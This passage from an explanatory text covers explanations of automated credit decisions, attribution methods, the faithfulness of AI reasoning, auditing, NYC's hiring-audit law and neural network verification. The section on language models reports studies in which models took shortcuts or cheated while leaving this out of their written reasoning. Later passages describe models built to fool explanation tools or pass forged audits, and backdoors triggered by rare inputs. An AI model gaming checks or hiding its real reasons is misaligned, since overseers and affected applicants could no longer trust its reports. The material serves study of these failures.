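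In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. However complex the calculation, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Vienna court may accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have altered the result. If that court confirms that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score she received, the agency must also explain the difference.

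A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow this. CK therefore depends on an official or a judge to check any information she is not allowed to see. The ruling does not decide her own case. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the national court must settle the dispute.

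### What a US lender must tell an applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Once an applicant has supplied everything the lender asked for, the lender has 30 days to send her specific reasons or tell her that she may request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The lender cannot say only that she failed to achieve a qualifying score, according to the text of Regulation B quoted in the bankers' forum thread *Reg B adverse action*. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires the principal reasons in its official interpretation and adds that giving more than four is unlikely to help. If a consumer report contributed to the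 refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes.

In 2022 the CFPB also warned lenders using learned models that they could not excuse a missing explanation on the grounds that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Under a 2023 circular, ticking a reason on the checklist in the CFPB's sample form satisfied the law only if that reason was specific and was a principal reason for the refusal (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

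The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with 65 others. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, stresses that the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretations did not change, and that the CFPB did not criticise the reasoning in the withdrawn guidance. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes concerned disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, according to Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB repeated its warning about learned models in Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. This may be a mix-up with the withdrawn warning, Circular 2022-03, but lenders must give applicants specific reasons either way. The CFPB is less likely to act against lenders that give poor reasons, because it also said in 2025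 that it was cutting back enforcement.

The American duty covers human decisions as well as automated ones, while the right that CK used applies only to automated ones. But an American lender can give the reason as "income too low for the amount requested" without stating what income would have been enough. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further than federal law on one point. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there must show customers all the data an AI used to deny a loan and let them correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment. If all 200 entries in a file are correct, the applicant would still not learn which of them led to the refusal, and with a large learned model the bank may not know either.

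### Shapley values

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for one output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort among the participants. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning models in 2017 under the name SHAP.

Suppose a model gives these estimates of the risk of default.

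| Applicant | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither low income nor high debt (the baseline) | 0.1 |
| Low income only | 0.2 |
| High debt only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Our applicant has both, and the lender wants to divide the extra 0.4 between them. If it adds low income first, the risk rises by 0.1, and high debt then adds another 0.3. If it adds high debt first, debt accounts for 0.1 and income for 0.3. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so each factor receives 0.2. With more inputs, the rule is

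share of input i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order and v is the model's score when only those inputs take the applicant's values. Twenty inputs form more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.25. If the applicant paid off her debt, only her low income would count against her, so her risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and she would get the loan. But she reads that her debt contributed 0.2, subtracts that from 0.5, and wrongly concludes that she would still be refused at 0.3. Correcting either factor alone lowers the risk by 0.3, because it also removes the extra risk that the two create together. Correcting both lowers it by 0.4, not 0.6. The shares divide the total correctly, but they do not show how much her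 risk would fall if she paid off the debt.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If the lender compares her with a typical customer who already has high debt and an adequate income, the starting risk is 0.2. Only income differs, so income gets the full 0.3 and debt gets nothing. The model, the applicant and the refusal have not changed, but a letter based on this comparison would not mention her debt.

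### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one case. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each one to get a score, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores and reports how much each input matters in that sum.

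With only two yes-or-no factors, there are four versions of our applicant. If her real application has a weight of 1, the two versions with one factor corrected have 0.5 each, and the version with both corrected has 0.1, the best-fitting sum gives each factor an effect of 0.26. Equal weights give 0.20. As the weight on the version with both corrected shrinks towards zero, the estimate approaches the true effect of correcting one factor, 0.30. LIME can therefore come close to the answer she wants, but the result depends on a setting that somebody at the bank chose and that she is unlikely to hear about.

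A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions under the GDPR without revealing the model's inner workings, and the Court of Justice's suggestion about variations in personal data is similar. A program searches for the smallest change to the application that would lead the model to approve it. At a threshold of 0.25, either less debt or a higher income would have been enough to get the loan. At a threshold of 0.15, the applicant would have needed both, so the explanation has to include both. The Shapley values would be 0.2 for each factor at either threshold, because they explain the score, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

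A counterfactual explanation is the most useful form for someone who plans to apply again, but it has gaps. The change that is smallest on paper may be hard to make, such as six more years in the same job. Where several changes would work, the lender decides which one to mention. An applicant who pays off a loan from her savings also lowers her account balance, which the model may count against her. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time she returns. Even a true counterfactual doesn't show that the rule is fair. If her address acts as a proxy for ethnicity in the model, she may learn that another 2,000 euros of income would have been enough, but not that a similar applicant across town didn't need it.

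### Proved limits of attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the trouble with Shapley values is not limited to small examples. Its theorems cover methods, including SHAP, that are complete (the shares add up to the difference between the score and the baseline) and linear (the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their shares). For moderately flexible models, including neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as how the score would respond to a small change.

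Suppose a model predicts risk from income alone. The baseline risk is 0.1, and an applicant who earns 24,000 euros has a predicted risk of 0.3. The inputs' shares must add up to the difference, so income receives 0.2. One such model might put the risk at 0.25 for someone earning 26,000 euros, while another puts it at 0.35 because of a quirk in its training data. For the applicant, income's share is 0.2 in both models, so she cannot tell from it whether a small pay rise would help or hurt.

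The theorems prove that attribution can fail in this way, but not how often it does in the models that banks use. In a scorecard that only adds up points, an input's share is exactly what the applicant would gain by bringing it to the baseline level. As a practical alternative to attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what one wants to know and then rerunning the model with the relevant input changed. A lender can do this in seconds, but the applicant can do it only if the lender lets her.

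In a 2022 study of what they called the disagreement problem, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that leading explanation methods often ranked the inputs to the same prediction differently, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. A US lender that has to state its principal reasons could therefore run several methods and report whichever answer suits it best. A developer can also deliberately build a model that produces misleading explanations, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. Their classifiers discriminated when they scored real people but not when they scored the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations pointed to harmless inputs.

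A readable copy of a model can mislead in the same way. The decision tree distilled from a grid controller did so because it relied on different measurements than the original network did.

### Whether explanations expose wrong decisions

An accurate explanation may not help readers notice a mistake. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and studies from 2026 mostly suggest the same.

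*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested several kinds of explanation for answers from large language models. Participants found the model's own reasoning traces least helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, with 56.5 per cent of ratings favourable. They gave the best ratings to explanations that the researchers had generated separately afterwards, which could not show how the model had reached its answer. The more convincing people found an explanation, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. Unhelpful explanations sometimes protected people from being misled, because people trusted the accompanying answers less and most of those answers were wrong.

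People can also read an explanation instead of checking the decision. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of recommended shift changes, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the explanation and looked less at the shift plan, where any error would have been visible.

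Explanations of a model's known weaknesses look more promising. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people did a parole task, and some of them saw a visual display of the AI's bias. Those who saw it made significantly fairer decisions than people who had unexplained advice or none, and their precision improved. The display made the software harder to use and did not significantly reduce automation bias, though a study this small could easily miss a modest reduction. Like the new allegation that helped child protection workers in Colorado, the display gave people information they could not have found in the case file, which an argument for the machine's answer does not do.

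People may also apply an accurate explanation to cases it doesn't fit. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) interviewed people about this tendency and asked them to predict a second applicant's score from explanations of the first applicant's. In the loan example, that would be a mistake, because low income receives a share of 0.2 for an applicant with high debt but only 0.1 for one without it.

### Rudin's case for readable models

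The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes. She wrote in 2019 that an after-the-fact explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and the original would be unnecessary. If an explanation is right for 90 per cent of applicants, the other 10 per cent get a false account and cannot tell that it is false.

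Rudin's second claim is that, contrary to what people expect, a readable model is often about as accurate as a black box, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan files. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, for anyone with more than three previous offences, and for nobody else. On the Broward County data, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box from home loan data and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and reported that it performed about as well as the black boxes they had tried.

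One statistical reason to expect such results is that when outcomes are noisy, as loan default and reoffending are, many different models reach almost the same accuracy, and a simple one is often among them.

One reply is that these examples favour simple models. Nobody has a short list of rules that reads an X-ray or a paragraph of text as well as a neural network does, because single pixels and words mean little by themselves. A small loss of accuracy can also matter when a lender decides a million applications a year. If a readable model is half a percentage point less accurate, the lender makes 5,000 more mistakes, some of which harm creditworthy borrowers. But a lender can measure this loss before it chooses a model, so one that has never built a readable model cannot know that it needs an opaque one.

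Critics also doubt that people use readable models well. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with help from a model, and showed some of them exactly how it worked. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because the display gave them too much to take in. Arkansas officials never learned how their home-care formula worked, even though it was readable, and Amsterdam's fraud model treated groups unequally despite being readable too.

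Most of this does not count against Rudin's position if its aim is to give correct reasons rather than to improve snap judgements. A lender with a points-based scorecard can give an applicant an exact reason, such as "you lost 40 points for two missed payments and needed 25 more", and she and her lawyer can check both the payments and the points. Anyone who reads the reoffending rules can see at once that they treat young men more harshly than young women, and can object. If the model were a black box, an investigator would have to run tests to discover this.

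### Reasons that language models state in words

If a bank asks a large language model why it rejected an applicant, the model composes a new explanation that is fluent and plausible, but nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the rejection. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can influence the answer, since the model uses it as input for what it writes next, but it may leave out whatever mattered most.

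Researchers test this by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) and justified their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a similar test in 2025 by adding hints to the questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so those rates may not hold for current ones.

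Training can widen the gap between the reasons a model gives for a decision and what caused it. Google examined a small training run, separate from its products, in which the training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The company looked for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good mark without doing the task properly, such as exploiting a weak test. According to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent during training, while terms related to them in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

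If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260, and the number missing from the model's reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave more shortcuts out of it.

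Training may make a model's reasoning less revealing even if it penalises only the final output. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments on simple artificial tasks in which researchers penalised a model only for admitting in its final output that it had cheated. The admission disappeared from its reasoning as well. A bank could have the same problem if it trained a model never to cite age in refusal letters. The model might stop mentioning age in its reasoning too, while still using it to make decisions.

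The bank can test a stated reason without seeing inside the model. If the refusal letter cites the applicant's short time in her current job, an employee can change eight months to eight years and resubmit the file, several times if the model's answers vary. If the application is still refused every time, the stated reason did not decide the case alone, though the test does not reveal the real reason.

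Interpretability researchers try to find the real cause of a decision by studying a network's internal activity. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. But when the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Their tracing method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs, and no lender could yet use these tools to write a refusal letter that an applicant could rely on.

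## Auditing a system from outside and inside

An applicant who receives an explanation learns about one decision. Someone has to examine many decisions together to find out whether a lender wrongly refuses more people from one district, or whether its model fails on a rare kind of file. An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour, data or workings by someone who can report faults. The auditor's findings depend first on what they are allowed to see.

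### Levels of access

Here is what an auditor of the bank's loan model could do with each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as published approval figures | Compare outcomes between groups | Whether similar applicants got different answers |
| Unlimited queries | Submit invented applications, alter one detail and compare the scores | How the model treats files she did not think to try |
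| Training data and documents | See what the model predicts, whose records it learned from and which faults the developer already knew about | How the finished model uses those data |
| The model's internals | Calculate which changes would alter a score, and study or retrain the network | Why the developer made its choices, and whether staff follow the score |

More technical access does not always reveal more. With the hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost, one design document naming the target would have pointed an auditor to the problem. Querying the software would have shown that the score rose with past spending, and examining its internal numbers would have shown the same thing in more detail, but neither would have shown that spending was a poor measure of need.

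### What queries miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss important faults. One reason is the number of possible inputs. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible combinations, which an auditor could test in 17 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. With 60 inputs, testing them all would take more than 36 million years. The auditor has to guess which combinations matter, and a developer who knows her tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries are also a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output only when a rare trigger appears, such as a request for exactly 10,417 euros.

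An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate the gradient, which is how quickly the score changes with each input, and use it to guide the search for failures. An auditor limited to queries can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time, but for a model with 1,000 inputs this takes about 1,000 queries for every step of the search. Internal access also lets an auditor train a copy of the model a little further, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

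Casper and colleagues also hope that internal access could show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. By querying the model, she can collect any number of examples in which it doesn't. If no program could work out the user's politics from the model's internal activity, she would have stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on them. But her failure to build such a program wouldn't prove that it's impossible, and the researchers acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

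*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries work on any kind of model, produce evidence about the actual system under audit, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Auditors may still want deeper access in some cases. Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite comes from image and language models, which accept a vast range of inputs. For a scorecard with 20 inputs, queries and good documents would probably be enough.

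### Secrecy, privacy and security

Companies object that auditors with deeper access could leak trade secrets or leak a model that criminals could misuse. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI law, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and describe ways to grant access without letting the model leave the company's servers. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that blocks copying, or develop tests on a mock model for the company to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements, and employees who move to a competitor may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors.

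These safeguards need further work. Some results that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the model, so someone would have to settle disputes over individual requests. Nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible enough for a thorough audit and fully secure.

Privacy is a separate problem, because training data contain other people's records. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals, which protects individuals but requires outsiders to trust whoever runs the code. Cofone and Strandburg suggest disclosing different things to different audiences. For example, an organisation could publish its error rates for each group and show more sensitive details only to a regulator.

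### How many tests are enough

Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that she cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence, which is roughly

p = 3/n.

If an auditor runs 1,000 tests and finds no failures, the system's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At a bank that makes a million decisions a year, that would mean 3,000 wrong decisions. To lower this upper bound to 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, she needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same bound.

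The tests must also resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Testing 30,000 slight variations on 300 files provides little more evidence than testing the 300 files. Even a properly drawn sample is representative only of the population it came from. Suppose the model fails on 1 in 50 applicants who have recently moved from abroad and on nobody else. If they make up 0.1 per cent of applicants, the overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000 and the model should pass. If the bank then opens branches near a port and their share rises to 5 per cent, the unchanged model will fail on 1 in 1,000 applicants, ten times the audited bound of 1 in 10,000.

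Comparing two groups requires a different calculation. Say a hiring tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, a ratio of exactly four-fifths. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For a gap of 5 points instead of 10, she would need about four times as many. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 2 per cent of applicants, even the 10-point gap takes nearly 10,000 applications to detect. A finding of no significant difference from a small employer may therefore mean only that too few people applied.

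Missing demographic data can also hide a gap in selection rates. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Black applicants state their race and the tool selects 200 of those 400. The auditor records a selection rate of 50 per cent. If the tool also selects 200 of the 600 who left the question blank, the true rate for all 1,000 is 40 per cent. A larger sample with the same pattern of answers would not correct the error.

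A pass applies only to the version that the auditor tested. If the developer retrains the model in March, the 30,000 clean tests from January don't support the bound for the new version. The auditor can rerun the old cases to look for new mistakes, but she also needs new cases, since the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool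 at least ten business days before using it.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, shows how little a published audit may establish. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and may not use software to infer missing demographic details. Several employers can pool their data even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of job. Pooling can hide a problem in particular jobs, as the combined figures for pymetrics did. The required audit also does not cover age, the basis of the group claim against Workday.

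In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

They may have been right, because employers have wide discretion over whether they are covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its recruiters' work. Outsiders cannot check those descriptions, so a missing report does not prove a violation. The researchers call this situation null compliance. The 18 reports would mean that 45 per cent had complied if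 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 6 per cent if 300 did. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The published results were mostly good, with only nine of 386 ratios between groups below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts separately, so fines can reach about $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more.

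For most of this period, employers had little reason to expect even the fine. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

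The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Interviews could show whether recruiters treat a score as one factor among many. The city could reduce the remaining doubt by requiring every large employer to declare which tools it uses and why any are exempt, so that failing to declare would be a violation.

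### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Under the New York law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. An auditor is not independent if she works for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. The audit fee does not disqualify her, but she may hope to be hired again next year.

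An employer can benefit from this arrangement even if every auditor is honest. A test with 80 per cent power misses a real gap one time in five. If an employer commissions three such audits on separate samples, the chance that at least one misses the gap is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³), and the employer can publish only that one. The auditor may also lack access to the training data and the model, because the law places its duties on employers but the vendor usually holds both.

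Evidence from pollution control suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make audits more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in 2013 in which some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat continued to hire their own environmental auditors. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors hired by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A regulator could copy the whole arrangement for audits of hiring software by charging employers a fee, assigning auditors at random and checking some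 of their results.

Financial auditing is a less drastic model. The company still pays its auditor, but in the United States the auditor must follow common standards and legal rules on conflicts of interest, which federal agencies enforce. Casper and colleagues cite these rules as a precedent for AI.

### Records for reconstructing a decision

An audit of 30,000 cases may show that a system is usually right, but not whether it was right about one woman's loan. To check that, the bank needs a log made at the time of the decision. Like a utility's record of its controller, the log should include the inputs, the model version, the output and the time. The inputs must be a copy of her data as the model received them, because her credit record may look different a month later. The bank should also record the threshold and the version of the software that prepared the data. If the log contains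 only "refused, 0.12", nobody can tell whether the threshold for refusal was 0.10 that day or whether a manager had already raised it to 0.13, which would make the refusal a mistake.

If an underwriter was involved, the log should record what was on her screen, how long she had the file open, what she decided and why. If the bank used a language model, it should keep the complete instructions, any documents the model retrieved and the exact output, since running the model again may produce a different answer.

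The applicant may dispute the bank's rule as well as its facts. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, distinguishes an explanation, such as a debt-to-income ratio above the limit, from a justification, such as a lending policy meant to protect customers from debts they can't afford. The applicant might show that the ratio is wrong, or argue that a fair-lending principle should override the policy. The log should therefore record which policy was in force.

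Diakopoulos also notes that operators sometimes withhold information from people who challenge them. A bank that controls its own log could alter it. To make later changes detectable, the bank can send an outside body a short digital fingerprint of each day's records, which would no longer match if anyone edited them. Detailed logs create a new store of private information, so the bank should limit who can read them and delete them once the appeal period ends.

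### Cryptographic proofs about a secret model

Cryptography may let an auditor check a model that a company refuses to show her. The company first publishes a commitment, a string of data that fixes one model without revealing it. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the auditor that the committed model passes a stated test but reveals nothing else about it. When a customer later applies, the company can prove that the same model produced her result, so it cannot pass the audit with one model and use another.

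Proving each prediction separately is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion internal numbers. An earlier fairness test needed 7,600 proofs, which would take 79 days at that speed. Even for a small network with 62,000 internal numbers, *FairZK* estimates that the earlier test would take about four days.

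FairZK calculates a limit on how far the model's average outputs for two groups can differ, and proves that the calculation is correct. It uses no individual predictions, only the model's internal numbers and summary statistics about the population, such as how far the two groups' average incomes differ and how widely incomes vary within each. The process took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million internal numbers. The limit may be well above the real difference, so a fair model could get a poor result. The guarantee also holds only if the bank's applicants match the statistics, which may come from a national census that includes many people who never apply for loans.

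A dishonest company that knows the audit data in advance can also defeat some schemes that use test cases. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) designed training data so that a model honestly trained on them would do well on the audit cases and badly elsewhere. One model could pass an audit that required 99 per cent accuracy but scored only about 30 per cent on new cases from the same population. Every cryptographic step was valid, and simple statistical checks did not expose the forged data. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

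One remedy is to make the company commit to its model before it sees the test cases, and to use fresh cases for each audit. An auditor who doesn't use cryptography should do the same, because the 3/n bound also fails if the company has prepared for the test.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the company chose the right test. For example, a company could have proved that the hospital software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. And a proof about the model doesn't show that the bank entered an applicant's income correctly or that an underwriter followed the score.

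## Proving limits in advance and enforcing them in operation

A system that passes 30,000 of an auditor's tests may still fail on an input she didn't try. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range. An engineer states a property that the system should have throughout that range, and a program called a verifier tries to prove it or to find a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

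### How a verifier reaches an answer

Suppose a tiny neural network steers a vehicle. It has two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and its output is a steering angle in degrees:

angle = max(0, x + y) + max(0, x − y).

The engineer wants to prove that the angle never exceeds 3. The verifier starts with rough bounds. Since x + y is at most 2, the first term is at most 2. The second is also at most 2, so the angle is at most 4. That bound is correct but too loose, because the two terms can't both reach 2 at once. The verifier splits each input's range at zero and repeats the calculation in the four resulting squares. The highest bound is now 3, which proves the property. If the engineer had tried to prove a maximum of 1.5, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x = 1, y = 0, where the angle is 2.

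*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which keep splitting the problem until they have an answer or run out of time, from incomplete ones, which calculate bounds once and may return "unknown". Incomplete verifiers are faster, and an "unknown" result doesn't mean the property is false.

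Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, a common unit in neural networks. It is off when the sum inside it is negative and on otherwise. Once a verifier has fixed which units are on, it only has to solve a set of linear inequalities, which computers do quickly. But each extra unit doubles the number of on-off combinations, so in the worst case there are soon too many to check.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

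Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 units in one hidden layer. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied a new verifier to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 ReLUs, units that can be either on or off, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The verifier extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, and split a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. Many units never needed splitting. They proved, for example, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away.

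Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers have now settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, within a limit of 116 seconds each. The table shows how the winning verifier did on these and some other problems.

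| Network | Internal numbers | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate holds in every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a region of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions stay close to the grid's limits when demand shifts | 62 | 6 | 1 |
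| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same, for between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many internal numbers as an ACAS Xu network, but the proofs about it are much narrower. They cover slight alterations to 18 particular pictures, and a proof for one picture doesn't apply to another. The proofs that cover every possible state of a system are about networks with a few thousand internal numbers. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main competition, but the entrants voted on which problems to include, so this result doesn't show how many networks in use could be verified.

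Verifiers contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample; the winner gave only one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI write the code over two months. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its results, so an output very close to a limit may cross it in operation.

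Limits on the behaviour of large language models mostly cannot be proved in advance. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a verifier that can only query a model cannot cover them all. GPT-2, a 2019 language model far smaller than current ones, has a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments, which can form about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of just eight fragments. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addressed a much narrower question, whether GPT-2's next word would stay the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. At one setting the researchers could certify this for 54 per cent of their samples, but only 40 per cent when they widened the safety margin enough to eliminate false certificates.

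### A monitor, a fallback and a switching rule

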